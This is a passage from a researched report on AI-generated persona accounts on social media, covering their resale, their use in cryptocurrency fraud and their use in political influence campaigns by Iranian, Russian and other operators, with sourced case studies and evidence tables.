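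The researchers also examined the 30 days before 61 national elections. Verification prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but not for Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp show a user's phone number, so a person who wants to pass as a local voter needs a local number, whereas a Facebook account from anywhere can comment on any election. The researchers think influence operations caused the rise, which is plausible, but the price data don't identify the buyers. Samuel Woolley of the University of Pittsburgh, who reviewed the paper, considered the method sound, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). WhatsApp told reporters that it also uses technical and behavioural signals to screen accounts, so a fake account may not survive even with a verified number.

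The Instagram account that sold for $6,000 in March cost as much as some 60,000 verified but empty accounts. The difference in price between it and an empty account is what buyers pay for followers. Someone starting a persona needs only an empty account, which costs ten cents, and AI-made pictures, which cost little. When Instagram deletes a persona, the operator's main loss is therefore the audience. Jessica Foster's million followers would have been worth about $15,000 at the March price, though her operator might well have earned more by keeping them.

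### Whether a persona's followers would stay

Synthetic personas are now being offered for sale. A seller on Flippa, a site where people trade online businesses, listed a five-month-old "viral AI influencer brand" built around a fictional character, with more than half a million followers on Instagram, TikTok and Facebook. The seller claimed a profit of $26,125 a month and said custom software ran everything. Bidding started at $90,990, the seller would accept no less than $121,320, and nobody had bid with 22 days left.

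The minimum price is about $240 per thousand followers, nearly five times the Fameswap average, but less than five months of the claimed profit. That seems low for an account earning that much, so the profit figure may be inflated, or the owner may expect a platform to remove the account.

A persona account is easier to sell intact than a human influencer's account. If a human influencer sells hers, followers will notice that somebody else is posting because the face changes. The seller of a persona can hand over the reference pictures and the generator trained on the character, so the buyer can post new pictures of the same woman the next day. A faceless channel can also stay much the same after a sale if the buyer keeps its style and voice. In both cases, the sale gives followers no reason to leave as long as the buyer changes nothing they would notice.

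A persona account should do worse than a facts channel if the buyer replaces its identity. Followers of a facts channel want facts or watchable videos and may not remember its name, while followers of a persona have often formed a parasocial relationship with her, which a new face ends. Nobody has measured this. The Turkish account suggests that followers leave more slowly than one would expect, but its followers may never have paid attention to it.

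A buyer, or the original operator, would therefore do better to keep the persona and change what it posts. The Indian student behind the Emily Hart persona did this when he turned her from a generic nurse into a Trump supporter. Indicator's *This network of AI thirst traps repeatedly promoted a gambling website* describes 23 Instagram accounts of AI-made women, with more than two million followers in total, that appeared to promote one gambling site. If the operators had planned the gambling promotion from the start, though, it was more a new way of earning money from the audience than a change of purpose.

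Both large studies would miss personas that change purpose but keep their name. Cuevas and colleagues count only accounts with a new handle and title. Elmas and colleagues came across 43 accounts of Russian origin that kept the same persona while adding political slogans and matching details, such as religion or race, to their profiles. They called this "purpose overloading" and left it out of their count because the accounts didn't hide who they had been. The 0.25% figure for YouTube is therefore weak evidence of how often operators redirect personas.

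How far the new subject is from the old one also matters. A persona who already posts about immigration can recommend a candidate to followers who probably agree, and a fitness model can recommend a supplement. Some owners switch to an unrelated subject. *How repurposed YouTube channels spread misinformation and undermine platform integrity* (Silverman, 2025) describes a channel that had shown embroidery to Brazilians and abruptly began posting in English about the trial of the rapper Sean "Diddy" Combs. Another went from short clips about Pakistani government benefits to half-hour AI-narrated videos about the same trial. It isn't clear whether either channel was sold. Few of the embroidery channel's subscribers are likely to have wanted the new videos, so the owner was probably counting on YouTube to recommend them to strangers, and the existing subscribers probably added little.

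Cuevas and colleagues would like YouTube to notify subscribers when a large channel changes its identity, and to let anyone look up its former names. They advise against shutting down the markets, because sellers would move somewhere harder to observe. Facebook already tells followers of popular pages when the page's name changes. Such a notice would have helped the subscribers of the facts channel, but not the followers of a persona who keeps her name and starts advertising a casino. Instagram's September 2026 label rule doesn't protect those followers either, because it only limits recommendations to people who don't follow the account.

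## Persona accounts used for fraud

An operator who has won people's trust can also steal from them, by persuading them to install malicious software, give up passwords or buy a worthless cryptocurrency. The best documented case is "American Patriot", a broadcast channel on the messaging app Telegram that had about 17,000 subscribers in 2026. Its supposed author was a conservative American veteran, but the operator was a Russian speaker working alone, who had accidentally left the files of his whole operation exposed online. *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, which the security company Trend Micro published after finding the files in May 2026, describes the operation.

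### The American Patriot channel

The operator opened the channel on 6 February 2021, a month after the attack on the Capitol. At the time, Facebook and Twitter were removing followers of QAnon, a conspiracy movement whose members believe that Trump is fighting a secret criminal elite, and many were moving to Telegram. For two years he mostly forwarded posts from two other channels that promoted fraudulent cryptocurrency tokens. From January 2023 he posted links to ordinary news sites such as Fox News and CNN, adding a few QAnon catchphrases.

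He began using AI-generated images in September 2025 and later had Google's Gemini write the posts. Trend Micro gives both September 2025 and early 2026 as the date of the move to AI content, perhaps because the images came first. The channel was more than four years old before he used AI for much of the work. Trend Micro gives no subscriber counts for earlier years, so it isn't clear whether the AI posts attracted any subscribers.

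The operator called his system "Quantum Patriot". Its scripts gave Gemini a news story and asked it to find a "hidden angle" and write as the channel's administrator, in the cryptic military style of QAnon's founding messages. An NBC report about Trump's talks with Iran, for example, became a post about the failing propaganda arm of "the Cabal". The scripts sent each draft to the operator privately and published it once he approved. He could also set them to publish everything without review, which helped when he was away or busy.

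He designed the system at the end of a working session of more than 12 hours and apparently went to sleep. When he came back, it had been posting every 20 minutes all night, and Russian slang for "bro" had slipped into the English. He had Gemini rewrite the schedule so that nothing went out between 3 and 6 a.m. Eastern time, a greeting appeared at 7, and most posts fell between 11 a.m. and 4 p.m. Even unattended, the software only repeated a task he had designed, so no autonomous agent was running the channel. Gemini had more freedom when it set up servers and corrected code on his instructions.

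His best documented attempt to rob subscribers came on 9 September 2025, when he posted a program called StellarMonster. He described it as a cryptocurrency wallet and offered a welcome bonus of up to about $380. The program gave him remote control of the subscriber's computer. It also prompted users to import an existing wallet by typing in its seed phrase, a list of words that lets anyone who has it take the money. He was only starting to use AI at the time, so the subscribers who saw the offer had joined a channel of forwarded posts and news links.

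He also announced his own token, HYPE, and asked Gemini how much one "pump and dump" could earn him. In a pump and dump, the organisers buy a token while it is almost worthless, promote it until other people's purchases push up the price, and then sell, leaving late buyers with tokens that few people want. He planned to wait until 5,000 people were active on a chatbot he launched in April 2026. He presented it as a terminal of the secret financial system that QAnon followers expect to replace the banks. Users got three free questions a day and earned more by recruiting others. The chatbot was not working properly when Trend Micro examined it.

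The operator appears to have earned very little. Trend Micro confirmed that he emptied at least one victim's wallet, but did not establish that the victim was one of his 17,000 subscribers. Public blockchain records of cryptocurrency transactions showed that the HYPE scheme broke down before it made any meaningful money. He also broke into 29 website administrator accounts and at least one company by guessing and buying passwords, which didn't require a persona. His costs were close to zero because he used AI access keys that he had probably stolen, so even a small return could have been a profit, not counting his time.

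The operator's files are unusually good evidence of his motive. He called subscribers "mammoths", Russian slang for people who are easy to fool. Trend Micro searched the channel for words such as "Putin" and "Ukraine", and none of the 1,317 messages it found argued for Russian interests. It concluded that he was more likely after money than political influence. Trend Micro sells protection against such attacks, and the case rests on its reading of files that outsiders haven't examined. But it stressed how little the operator made, which a company trying to exaggerate the threat would be unlikely to do.

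### War scares on X

A network of accounts on X made much more money in a single day. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces cryptocurrency transactions, described it in posts on 23 March 2026, two of which appear in EtherWorld's *ZachXBT Exposes Fake News Crypto Scam Ring*. By his account, the operator bought X accounts that already had followers, posted alarming news about war and politics several times a day, and reposted it from the network's other accounts. The stories were exaggerated or invented. They drew millions of views, partly because large accounts outside the network replied to or quoted them, according to *Coordinated Network of X Accounts Manufacturing Geopolitical Panic* (Dolor, 2026). The operator then promoted a fake giveaway or a token and changed the usernames.

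At least one of the accounts, @wanglaurentceo, was a synthetic persona. ZachXBT described it as an AI-made Asian version of Mario Nawfal, a prominent X personality, according to BeInCrypto's *If Meme Coin Scammers Can Do This*. Published reports of his findings don't give the number of other accounts with invented faces.

On 22 February 2026, ten of the accounts promoted a token called ORAMAMA and never mentioned it again. ZachXBT estimated from blockchain records that the scheme made a six-figure profit, or at least $10,000 per account. The operator's spending on accounts is unknown. Ten X accounts at the median asking price that Beluri and colleagues found would have cost $170, though accounts that can reach millions of people probably cost more.

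FinanceFeeds' *Crypto Fraud Ring Exploited War Fears on X, Says ZachXBT* describes the operators as using the conflict between the United States and Iran to build audiences before promoting the tokens. The dates don't fit that order well, since the war began on 28 February, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026), six days after the ORAMAMA promotion. Earlier scares may have helped to sell the token, but people who followed the accounts because of the war arrived too late to buy it. ZachXBT suspected that the operator was collecting this newer audience for another scam. X suspended the 11 accounts he first identified and five more he found later, and nobody has documented a second sale.

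ZachXBT's main evidence that a single operator ran all 11 accounts is that they blocked him at nearly the same time, but several people sharing a chat group could have done that. The articles about the network all repeat his findings, so they don't confirm them independently. Anyone can check the token transactions on the blockchain, but the transactions alone don't identify who controlled the X accounts. X's suspensions suggest that the accounts broke its rules, but don't show that they were used for fraud.

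### Invented experts on other people's YouTube channels

Fraudsters on YouTube have used AI-made presenters in a similar way. In January 2025, the Swiss government's cyber security centre described a channel with a supposed cryptocurrency expert who was probably AI-generated. The channel had gained about 100,000 followers in one day, which suggests that somebody had bought them (Swiss NCSC, *Week 1*, 2025). Every video offered viewers a way to unlock a supposed hidden AI feature in TradingView, a charting service, by running code on their computers. The code installed software that steals passwords and can empty cryptocurrency wallets.

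Gen Digital's *How AI-Generated Personas, Deepfake Tactics and Scripts Are Powering the Next Wave* appears to describe the same campaign. The presenter was usually called "Thomas Harris" or "Thomas Roberts". One of his videos was on a verified channel with 110,000 subscribers that the fraudsters had apparently hijacked or bought. Some of the other channels dated back to 2011. Kantra's *How AI Crypto Influencers on YouTube Are Stealing Real Money* (2025) counts more than 500 videos with Harris and similar characters.

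The fraudsters may have been mainly targeting strangers rather than the channels' subscribers. They made at least some of the videos unlisted, which kept them off the channel's page and out of search results, and paid YouTube to show them as advertisements. One channel had nearly half a million subscribers, but its video had only 12,000 views. A stranger who clicked saw a verified channel with a large following, so the old audience served mainly to make the channel look trustworthy.

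Harris was also only partly synthetic. Gen Digital, which sells security software, could find no real person behind the face and called him completely AI-generated. But after a reader pointed to three actors for hire, Kantra agreed that the fraudsters had based the invented Harris on footage of real actors, who took no part in the scam videos.

*Smart Contract Scams*, by the security firm SentinelLABS, has the only figures for comparing AI-made presenters with apparently human ones. It covers YouTube tutorials for a supposed trading bot. Viewers who followed the steps set up a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) and put money into it, which the fraudster could then withdraw.

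Two schemes using tutorials with apparently AI-made narrators took in about $15,000 and $28,000. A third, whose narrator showed no significant signs of AI, took in about $902,000. The instructions called for a deposit of at least half an ether, then worth about $1,840. If every deposit met that minimum, the schemes received at most 8, 15 and 489 deposits, respectively.

These figures don't prove that viewers trust a human face more. The third video had 387,000 views, but SentinelLABS does not give views for the other two. The fraudsters also used the third wallet in several copies of the program, so some of its total may have come from other videos. The third video was on a channel full of film and television clips, and SentinelLABS could not tell whether the fraudster had built up the channel or bought it.

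### Facebook pages that grew with AI images

Operators were already building audiences with AI images, and taking over other people's audiences, when image generators were much cruder. *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) covers 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The median page had 81,000 followers in April 2024. Houses and cabins were the most common subject, appearing on 43 pages, while 28 pages showed children. Few of the pages were probably synthetic persona accounts, since a typical caption such as "Made it with my own hands" accompanied a different invented person each time.

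Fifty of the pages had changed their names, often from names on an unrelated subject. "Life Nature" had belonged to a touring band, Rock the Nation USA, and had about 9,400 followers. In late December 2023 someone renamed it and began posting AI images, and it gained 328,900 followers in a week. The band's booking agent told 404 Media that the page had been hacked. Other pages had belonged to a church in Georgia, a windmill seller and a business offering services for horses, and the new operators had either stolen or repurposed them.

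The stolen band page was more useful to the thief for its age and history than for the band's followers, who soon made up less than 3% of the total. It isn't clear how many of the new followers were real people. DiResta and Goldstein found that some pages' follower counts jumped after a name change, before the operator had posted anything that could explain the increase.

Many operators used the pages to earn advertising income rather than to steal, putting a link in the first comment to a website full of advertisements. On pages that DiResta and Goldstein classed as scams, operators implied that they sold the animals, houses or designs in the pictures. Accounts that appeared to be fake then approached people who had commented, offering goods that did not exist or asking for personal details. Admiring comments on obviously generated pictures help fraudsters find people who might believe other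 false claims.

DiResta and Goldstein also classed pages as scams if the operators had stolen them, bought them or lied about who they were, so a page could qualify without anybody losing money. The researchers did not count victims or losses, or interview the operators, and some pages were growing with no visible purpose. They found the pages through repeated captions, visible errors in the pictures and their own Facebook feeds, so they were more likely to find careless operators. Meta told them it had acted against the inauthentic pages.

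### Grown for fraud or turned to it later

Some operators built an audience for fraud, while others took over an existing one. The table includes accounts from Graphika's *Deepfakes Seek Deep Pockets* (2026), which found 22 Facebook accounts showing AI-made American and Israeli soldiers. The accounts' administrators were mostly in Pakistan, Indonesia and Kosovo.

| Case | Where the audience came from | Start of the fraud | Known takings |
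|---|---|---|---|
| American Patriot, Telegram | The operator built it from 2021 | Promoted fraudulent tokens from the start; posted the fake wallet in September 2025 | At least one wallet emptied |
| War-scare accounts, X | Bought with the accounts | After purchase | Six figures from one token |
| "Thomas Harris" channels, YouTube | Apparently hijacked or bought | After the takeover | Unknown |
| Trading-bot tutorials, YouTube | Built or bought | Unclear | About $15,000, $28,000 and $902,000 |
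| Pages with AI images, Facebook | Built, stolen or repurposed | Varied; many operators wanted advertising income instead | Not measured |
| AI-made soldiers, Facebook | Apparently built by the operators | Apparently from the start | Unknown |

American Patriot looks like an audience built for fraud, because its first posts already promoted fraudulent tokens. It is harder to prove that the operator intended fraud in 2021, because his remarks about "mammoths" and pump-and-dump profits come from files of his later work with Gemini. He might have begun as a believer who forwarded whatever QAnon channels were sharing, then posted news links for more than two years before deciding to defraud his readers. Trend Micro doesn't report whether he earned anything from the tokens he promoted in the early years, so his total income from the channel could exceed the known thefts.

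The soldier accounts were probably dishonest from the start, since the women in their videos asked viewers to contact them directly. Graphika inferred that the operators wanted either to run romance scams or to sell vaguely described "fan page" subscriptions, but reported no victims. Squire, in *Are AI Influencers the New Face of Social Media Scams?*, had found no evidence of AI-influencer accounts conducting romance fraud. She writes that chatbots often handle the first contact in romance scams, but people usually take over to get the money.

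On X and YouTube, fraudsters mostly bought or hijacked accounts and gave them an invented presenter. This is quicker than building a following. American Patriot's operator spent four and a half years on his channel before he posted the fake wallet, while a buyer can start at once and replace an account if it is suspended. Nobody has shown that the followers these accounts already had were attached to the new persona.

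None of these cases shows an operator who built a large following for a synthetic persona without theft in mind and later robbed those followers. An operator with paying subscribers has a reason not to, since one complaint could get the account closed and end its regular income. Investigators could also miss such a case. Most of the known frauds came to light through malicious software or cryptocurrency payments, which leave traces that outsiders can examine. If an operator used private messages to persuade a follower to send a bank transfer or gift cards, only the operator, the follower, the platform and perhaps the bank would have a record, and the follower might be too embarrassed to report it.

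## Persona accounts used for political influence

Investigators can often trace a fraudster's money, but an operator who only wants to change people's minds may leave no payments to trace. Researchers therefore know a good deal about what political persona accounts post, but seldom know who runs them or why. The largest group they have found is the pro-Trump personas that spread on TikTok in the months before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

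### Pro-Trump personas before the midterms

The New York Times began tracking videos of fake pro-Trump avatars in January 2026 and found at least 304 TikTok accounts posting them. The Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) at Purdue University found another dozen accounts on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. Eric Nelson of Alethea, a company that investigates online threats, found nine more on YouTube. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026) reprints the Times investigation.

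The personas were mostly good-looking men and women who flirted with the camera while giving their opinions on the war in Iran, abortion or the singer Bad Bunny. None of the accounts the Times reviewed disclosed that its character was AI-generated.

Many of the accounts evidently had a common source. In three videos, a blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court told viewers that if they supported Trump, they had just made a friend. The captions were identical, including a missing space before "and". At least 13 bios contained the same garbled sentence. Some characters, such as a woman in a wheelchair and a Black woman in a red Trump cap and aviator sunglasses, appeared on several accounts. One operator could have run all these accounts, or many beginners could have bought the same templates. Most accounts claimed to be in American states, but their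 captions praised the president in English that few Americans would write, including the spelling "presidont".

The operators sometimes changed a character's face. The Times followed one account from early February, just after it began posting. Its character started as a brown-eyed brunette and changed six times over 37 videos, gaining blond hair and blue eyes along the way, so followers are unlikely to have grown attached to one particular woman. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, a co-director of GRAIL, thought operators might be making such small changes to suit particular audiences. Zuhair Lakhani, a co-founder of the AI advertising start-up Doublespeed, estimated that each post cost $1 to $3, so all 37 videos may have cost $37 to $111.

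Several persona accounts had passed 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views, although bots may have inflated the figures. Some followers may also have been trying to gain followers of their own. In a TikTok video described in *Fervent and fake*, an AFP article in The Star, a persona promises to follow anyone who comments that they voted for Trump.

The best-known persona is a platinum blonde with more than 51,000 TikTok followers. She spoke with a heavy foreign accent in her first two videos, on 15 January, and with an American accent the next day. Trump reposted one of her videos to his own followers. In it, she made unfounded corruption allegations against Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California.

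Zach Parkinson, the communications director of the Republican National Committee, said the committee had nothing to do with the accounts. His denial doesn't cover individual campaigns, outside groups or their contractors. Neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted found a similar left-leaning network. AFP mentions anti-Trump AI accounts, but its example is a satirical Facebook page that shows the president riding a tricycle in grubby clothes, not a persona account.

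TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and reported "zero indication of covert influence operations". It concluded that spammers were running them to attract engagement, and said it was removing them. TikTok can see login records that outsiders can't, which gives its conclusion some weight. But it did not publish its evidence, and finding spam is less embarrassing for a platform than finding a hidden political campaign. No later report has named an operator.

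Even if the operators were spammers, their videos could affect voters. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI, thought that so many near-identical videos could give the false impression that most people support Trump. No single persona would need many followers for this to happen, because TikTok's feed could show a viewer ten different women in an evening.

### Models and jewellery sellers

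The Times identified the pro-Trump personas by their political videos. In *Only Skin Deep*, Fecher, Warren and colleagues (2025) describe accounts that were more like commercial accounts with politics added. Their team at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, which investigates online deception, found a small network of AI-assisted accounts before the 2024 presidential election. The operators posed as models, jewellery sellers and artists, and all the accounts promoted the same partisan view.

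The researchers think the operators chose these identities to reach particular online communities. Someone who follows a jewellery maker may have no interest in political accounts, and may be less wary of a remark about the election from her than from a campaign. The study is the closest documented parallel to accounts that attract followers with other content and then show them political posts.

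Disguising political content is different from repurposing an account. An operator who posts both necklaces and politics from the start is using the necklaces as a disguise, and followers learn early on that the account is political. An operator who posts only necklaces for a year and then endorses a candidate has changed the account's purpose. *Only Skin Deep* provides evidence of the first practice.

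### Invented Iranian women soldiers

In late February 2026, around the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran, dozens of TikTok accounts began showing AI-generated women in flight suits and Revolutionary Guard uniforms beside fighter jets. The women said "Habibi, come to Iran," imitating a popular type of travel video. In reality, Iran bars women from combat roles.

The videos got more than 25 million views within days, according to Alethea's *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength*. Most of the accounts were created that same month, and many had names such as fatimah_8292 or a random string of letters. All used the same caption about freedom, justice and human rights. Operators also added hashtags from Iran's protest movement, including #WomanLifeFreedom, so that people looking for news of dissidents would find videos of smiling pilots instead. The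 BBC had also found that most accounts posting such videos were less than a month old, according to NDTV's *Are Iranian Women In Combat Against US, Israel?*.

Some accounts gained hundreds of thousands of followers within days, while others had millions of likes and no followers. A new TikTok account can easily have many more likes than followers, but if millions of real people had liked a video, at least a few would have followed the account. Alethea also found near-identical comments such as "Iran strong" under the videos and concluded that somebody was probably inflating the figures, so an unknown share of the 25 million views may have come from bots.

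Alethea considers the videos an apparent information operation, but it could not establish who was behind them. Its main evidence is the timing, which would also fit a spammer because millions of people were looking for videos about Iran that week. Alethea also uses the case to advertise its detection software. TikTok removed all 52 accounts that researchers had flagged, for breaking its rules on spam, fake engagement and AI-generated content, according to ThePrint. Similar videos kept appearing on Instagram and Facebook.

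These accounts had only ever posted the pilots and other material favourable to the regime. Their operators had no earlier audience to redirect, and TikTok removed the accounts before anyone could redirect their new audience.

### Iranian accounts that changed subject within a day

Another Iranian network did use followers it had already gathered. In *From Texas to Tehran*, Murray and Linvill (2026) link at least 62 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Some wrote in Spanish and posed as people living in Texas, California, Venezuela or Chile. Others wrote in English and posed as Scottish, English or Irish.

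Before the war, accounts posing as Scottish posted landscape photographs and arguments for independence, while accounts posing as Irish argued for a united Ireland. Real Scottish and Irish people replied to them, Ella Murray said in *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026). One operator, posing as British, gave himself away by starting a hashtag with a Persian letter.

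The accounts switched to Iranian propaganda about the war within 24 hours of the first strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post. They posted the same footage of Iranian strikes with the same hashtags, and some later praised Ayatollah Ali Khamenei as a martyr. Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub, told Tuquero (2026) that Iranian operators set up such accounts by hand, join particular communities and later use the influence they gained there.

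This is the clearest case of an identified operator turning an existing audience to a new subject, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about synthetic personas. Most of the profile pictures were either stolen or AI-generated, and published figures don't separate the two. The accounts were also political from the start. Murray and Linvill describe the accounts' earlier posts as divisive material that already served Iran's interests, so the operators probably had the same aim when they changed the subject in February.

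The audience may also have been small. Fox News' *Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts* reports that the part of the network on Meta's platforms had fewer than 2,000 followers in total. But most of the accounts were on X, so this count leaves out most of the network.

In August 2026, Meta removed a different Iran-based network of four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts with a larger following. The operators posed as American activists, students and graphic designers. About 79,400 accounts followed one or more of the network's pages of political memes, some of them AI-made, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). These accounts followed the pages for memes rather than to follow a particular person. The operators also wrote to politicians and news outlets to propose joint posts,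 but every attempt failed. Meta rated the network's reach as "moderate", which is high for a state-backed campaign.

### An entertainment account that turned to Polexit

A Polish-language TikTok account called Prawilne_Polki, roughly "Righteous Polish Women", changed its subject sharply to "Polexit". Its videos showed AI-generated young women in T-shirts with Polish flags calling for Poland to leave the European Union.

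An account that promoted Poland's exit from the EU had existed since May 2023 under another name. According to the Polish fact-checkers of Konkret24, its owner was probably an English speaker who posted entertainment unrelated to Poland. On 13 December 2025 someone renamed the account, gave it a description ending in "#polexit", and published two videos of AI-made women and a graphic asking about right-wing parties. *AI-generated videos showing young and attractive women promote Poland's EU exit* (Galka Reczko, 2025) reports that the account already had an established following. Within two weeks the new videos had about 200,000 views and 20,000 likes.

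Few of those views can have come from the old followers, who had followed the account for English-language entertainment and mostly wouldn't have understood Polish. The operator probably chose the account for its age and follower count, or because they already had it. TikTok's feed then showed the videos to new viewers.

Polskie Radio's *AI-generated videos promote 'Polexit' to young Polish audiences* (2025) reports that the AI-made women also appeared after the change, and that each video showed a different one. So nobody had followed the account for an invented woman who later started talking about the EU.

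The Polish government blamed Russia because the recordings contained Russian syntax, and asked the European Commission to investigate TikTok, according to LexisNexis' *Poland urges Brussels to probe TikTok over AI-generated content*. A member of parliament made a similar point about the word "prawilne", which resembles the Russian for "correct". But the word is also Polish prison slang, so a Polish speaker might well choose it. Aleksandra Wójtowicz of the Polish Institute of International Affairs said it wasn't clear who was behind the videos. She thought someone might have been testing reactions, or starting a campaign that TikTok caught early. TikTok has since removed the account.

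### Pundits that replace one another

The same practice is more widespread on YouTube, though the political motives there are less certain. In *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) found more than 300 accounts and channels on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites that posted commentary by AI-made experts or deepfakes of real ones. One invented pundit appeared on 154 channels and talked about silver and gold so often that viewers turned the character into a meme.

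Most of the channels dated from 2026, but a few went back as far as 2007. Some owners had deleted their old videos and started again with a new subject or a different persona. Anti-Western and pro-Chinese comments came up repeatedly, although much of the commentary was factual and unbiased. Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators or confirm that they worked together, and they think some of the channels may have been run for advertising income. YouTube removed more than 200 of the channels.

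Most of the YouTube videos were labeled as altered or synthetic, but viewers still subscribed and asked the pundits questions. These viewers may care more about the subject a pundit covers than about whether the pundit is real. If so, an operator can replace a pundit without losing the audience, as long as the new one covers the same subject, such as the price of silver.

### Campaigns that do without an audience

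The Russia-linked campaign against Democratic candidates in autumn 2026 hardly used personas. From early September, bots on X posted AI-made videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appeared to attack the Democrats and, in some clips, urge people to join a campaign called #AllDemocratsAreCriminals, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). The operators of the bot network, which researchers call Matryoshka, put the logos of real news outlets on the clips.

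Celebrities are already familiar and credible, so the operators who deepfaked them didn't need to spend months making an invented woman familiar. They also faked the clips' popularity. A clip could get 200,000 views in its first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts, according to Bloomberg's findings as summarised in Meduza's *deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026). Two Democratic lawmakers on the congressional intelligence committees said a classified report attributes the campaign to Moscow.

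A separate Russian group, known as Storm-1516, probably reached more real people. In a video posted on X on 20 October, a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual assault. The video got more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Another video, attacking Sherrod Brown in Ohio, used the names and photographs of his real former staff. Linvill attributed both videos to Storm-1516 because the accounts that shared them had shared the group's earlier material, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

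Jessica Brandt, former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that Russia usually uses other people's audiences instead of building its own. In 2020 it recruited unwitting freelance journalists, and in 2024 it secretly paid right-leaning American influencers with large followings. In October, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim about Talarico to people who asked, so it reached users who had never seen the video. An operator who can pay a real influencer or fake a famous one has less use for an account like Jessica Foster's.

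*Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes a campaign aimed at Canadians that used 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts. The accounts took videos of real influencers and used AI to replace the voices and redraw the lips, so that the influencers appeared to talk about the trade war between Canada and the United States. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which got 22.1 million plays. About 18 million of those plays (82%) were on TikTok, where the network had only about 30,500 followers registered in Canada and the United States, so almost all the plays must have come from people who didn't follow the accounts.

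The network's operators are almost certainly outside North America, and Steel found no visible way for them to earn money. Their message was also inconsistent. In one reel they made the finance influencer Andrei Jikh say that Canada's economy was collapsing, and in another that the country was building a future without the United States. Someone trying to persuade Canadians of one opinion would be unlikely to post both, but someone collecting followers to sell later might, as might someone who only wanted Canadians to argue.

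### Donovan and Schiff on what the accounts are for

Joan Donovan, a Boston University researcher, was discussing accounts like Jessica Foster's, which combine patriotism with paid pictures, when she warned of a future "bot army" spreading propaganda. In a Washington Post report, she said AI has helped such accounts multiply because they are easy to create, can be adjusted endlessly and offer a clear way to earn money. Political content also helps their pictures reach people's feeds.

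Daniel Schiff, co-director of GRAIL, thinks the operators mostly want money. He told AFP that many of them use politics "as a means rather than an end", and expected AI-made political messages to increase before the election, mainly for profit. One pro-Trump persona's Instagram bio linked to a shop selling Trump-themed artwork for up to $500.

The cases of the Indian student behind Emily Hart and the protest videos that Maldita.es investigated both support Schiff's view, but it is harder to apply to accounts that sell nothing. PolitiFact examined pages of AI-made American service members and found that many didn't appear to be seeking money, though some gave a telephone number or a website. Their operators may be waiting until they have enough followers for TikTok's rewards programme, or they may never have wanted money, and the pages look the same from outside in either case.

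Donovan is explaining why operators start these accounts, while Schiff is worried about what could happen to them afterwards, so their views are compatible. An operator who cares only about profit is, if anything, more likely to sell to a propagandist than one with political convictions. Lakhani told the Times that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had all asked Doublespeed for political work. He said the company had refused, but that many competitors accept such contracts, which he described as larger and very tempting. He had an obvious reason to make his company look principled, but little to gain by inventing the demand.

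Political customers, however, wanted Doublespeed to supply new personas. Whether they would also pay for an old one depends on how much they value its followers. At $1 to $3 a post, a campaign can flood TikTok's feed without buying an existing audience, so Donovan's scenario is possible there but often unnecessary.

Instagram's September 2026 rule limits how unlabelled personas reach strangers but not how they reach existing followers. This gives a propagandist who wants to use an unlabelled persona there more reason than before to buy one that already has a large following. Nobody has yet reported such a purchase.

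### What would prove a change of purpose

To prove that someone repurposed a synthetic persona for politics, an investigator would need saved posts showing that the account presented an invented, AI-made person and attracted followers with non-political content. The investigator would also need the date the political posts began, follower counts from before and after, and ideally signs that the old followers saw the new posts, such as comments from the same people. To establish whether the original operator changed course or a buyer took over, the investigator would need payment records, messages or a confession.

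| Case | AI-made person before any change | What first attracted followers | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Trump personas, TikTok | Yes | Apparently politics | None |
| Lifestyle accounts in the Clemson study | Yes, AI-assisted | Modelling, jewellery and art, mixed with politics | None dated |
| Iranian women soldiers, TikTok | Yes | The war and military imagery | None |
| Revolutionary Guard network, mostly X | Partly; many pictures were stolen | Local politics | To war propaganda, within a day |
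| Prawilne_Polki, TikTok | No | English-language entertainment | To Polexit, 13 December 2025 |
| Emily Hart, Instagram | Yes | Pictures of a nurse | To pro-Trump posts, early 2026 |

None of these cases meets the whole standard. Emily Hart comes closest, since her operator kept the same invented woman, changed her subject and explained why. But he did this when she had hardly any followers. The YouTube facts channel that began covering the war in Ukraine had a large audience but no persona.

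The lack of a proven case would be stronger evidence if anyone were looking systematically. Konkret24 could reconstruct the history of Prawilne_Polki only because the old entertainment videos were still on the page. A more careful operator would have deleted them, as the owners of some of the channels in *Pundit by Prompt* did. Nobody archives the hundreds of thousands of personas, such as fitness models and nurses, that could later be used for politics.

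The platforms are better placed to tell whether an account used to be about something else, because they can see its earlier names, where its owner logs in from and who followed it before the change. TikTok has published its conclusion about the 304 pro-Trump accounts, but not the records that would show whether any of them had changed topic.

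## Tests of detection by people, software and platforms

People discovered the known persona accounts by recognising them as fake, often through a small mistake such as Jessica Foster's name tape or the same missing space in several captions. How many others go unnoticed depends on how well viewers, software and platforms can tell them from real people's accounts.

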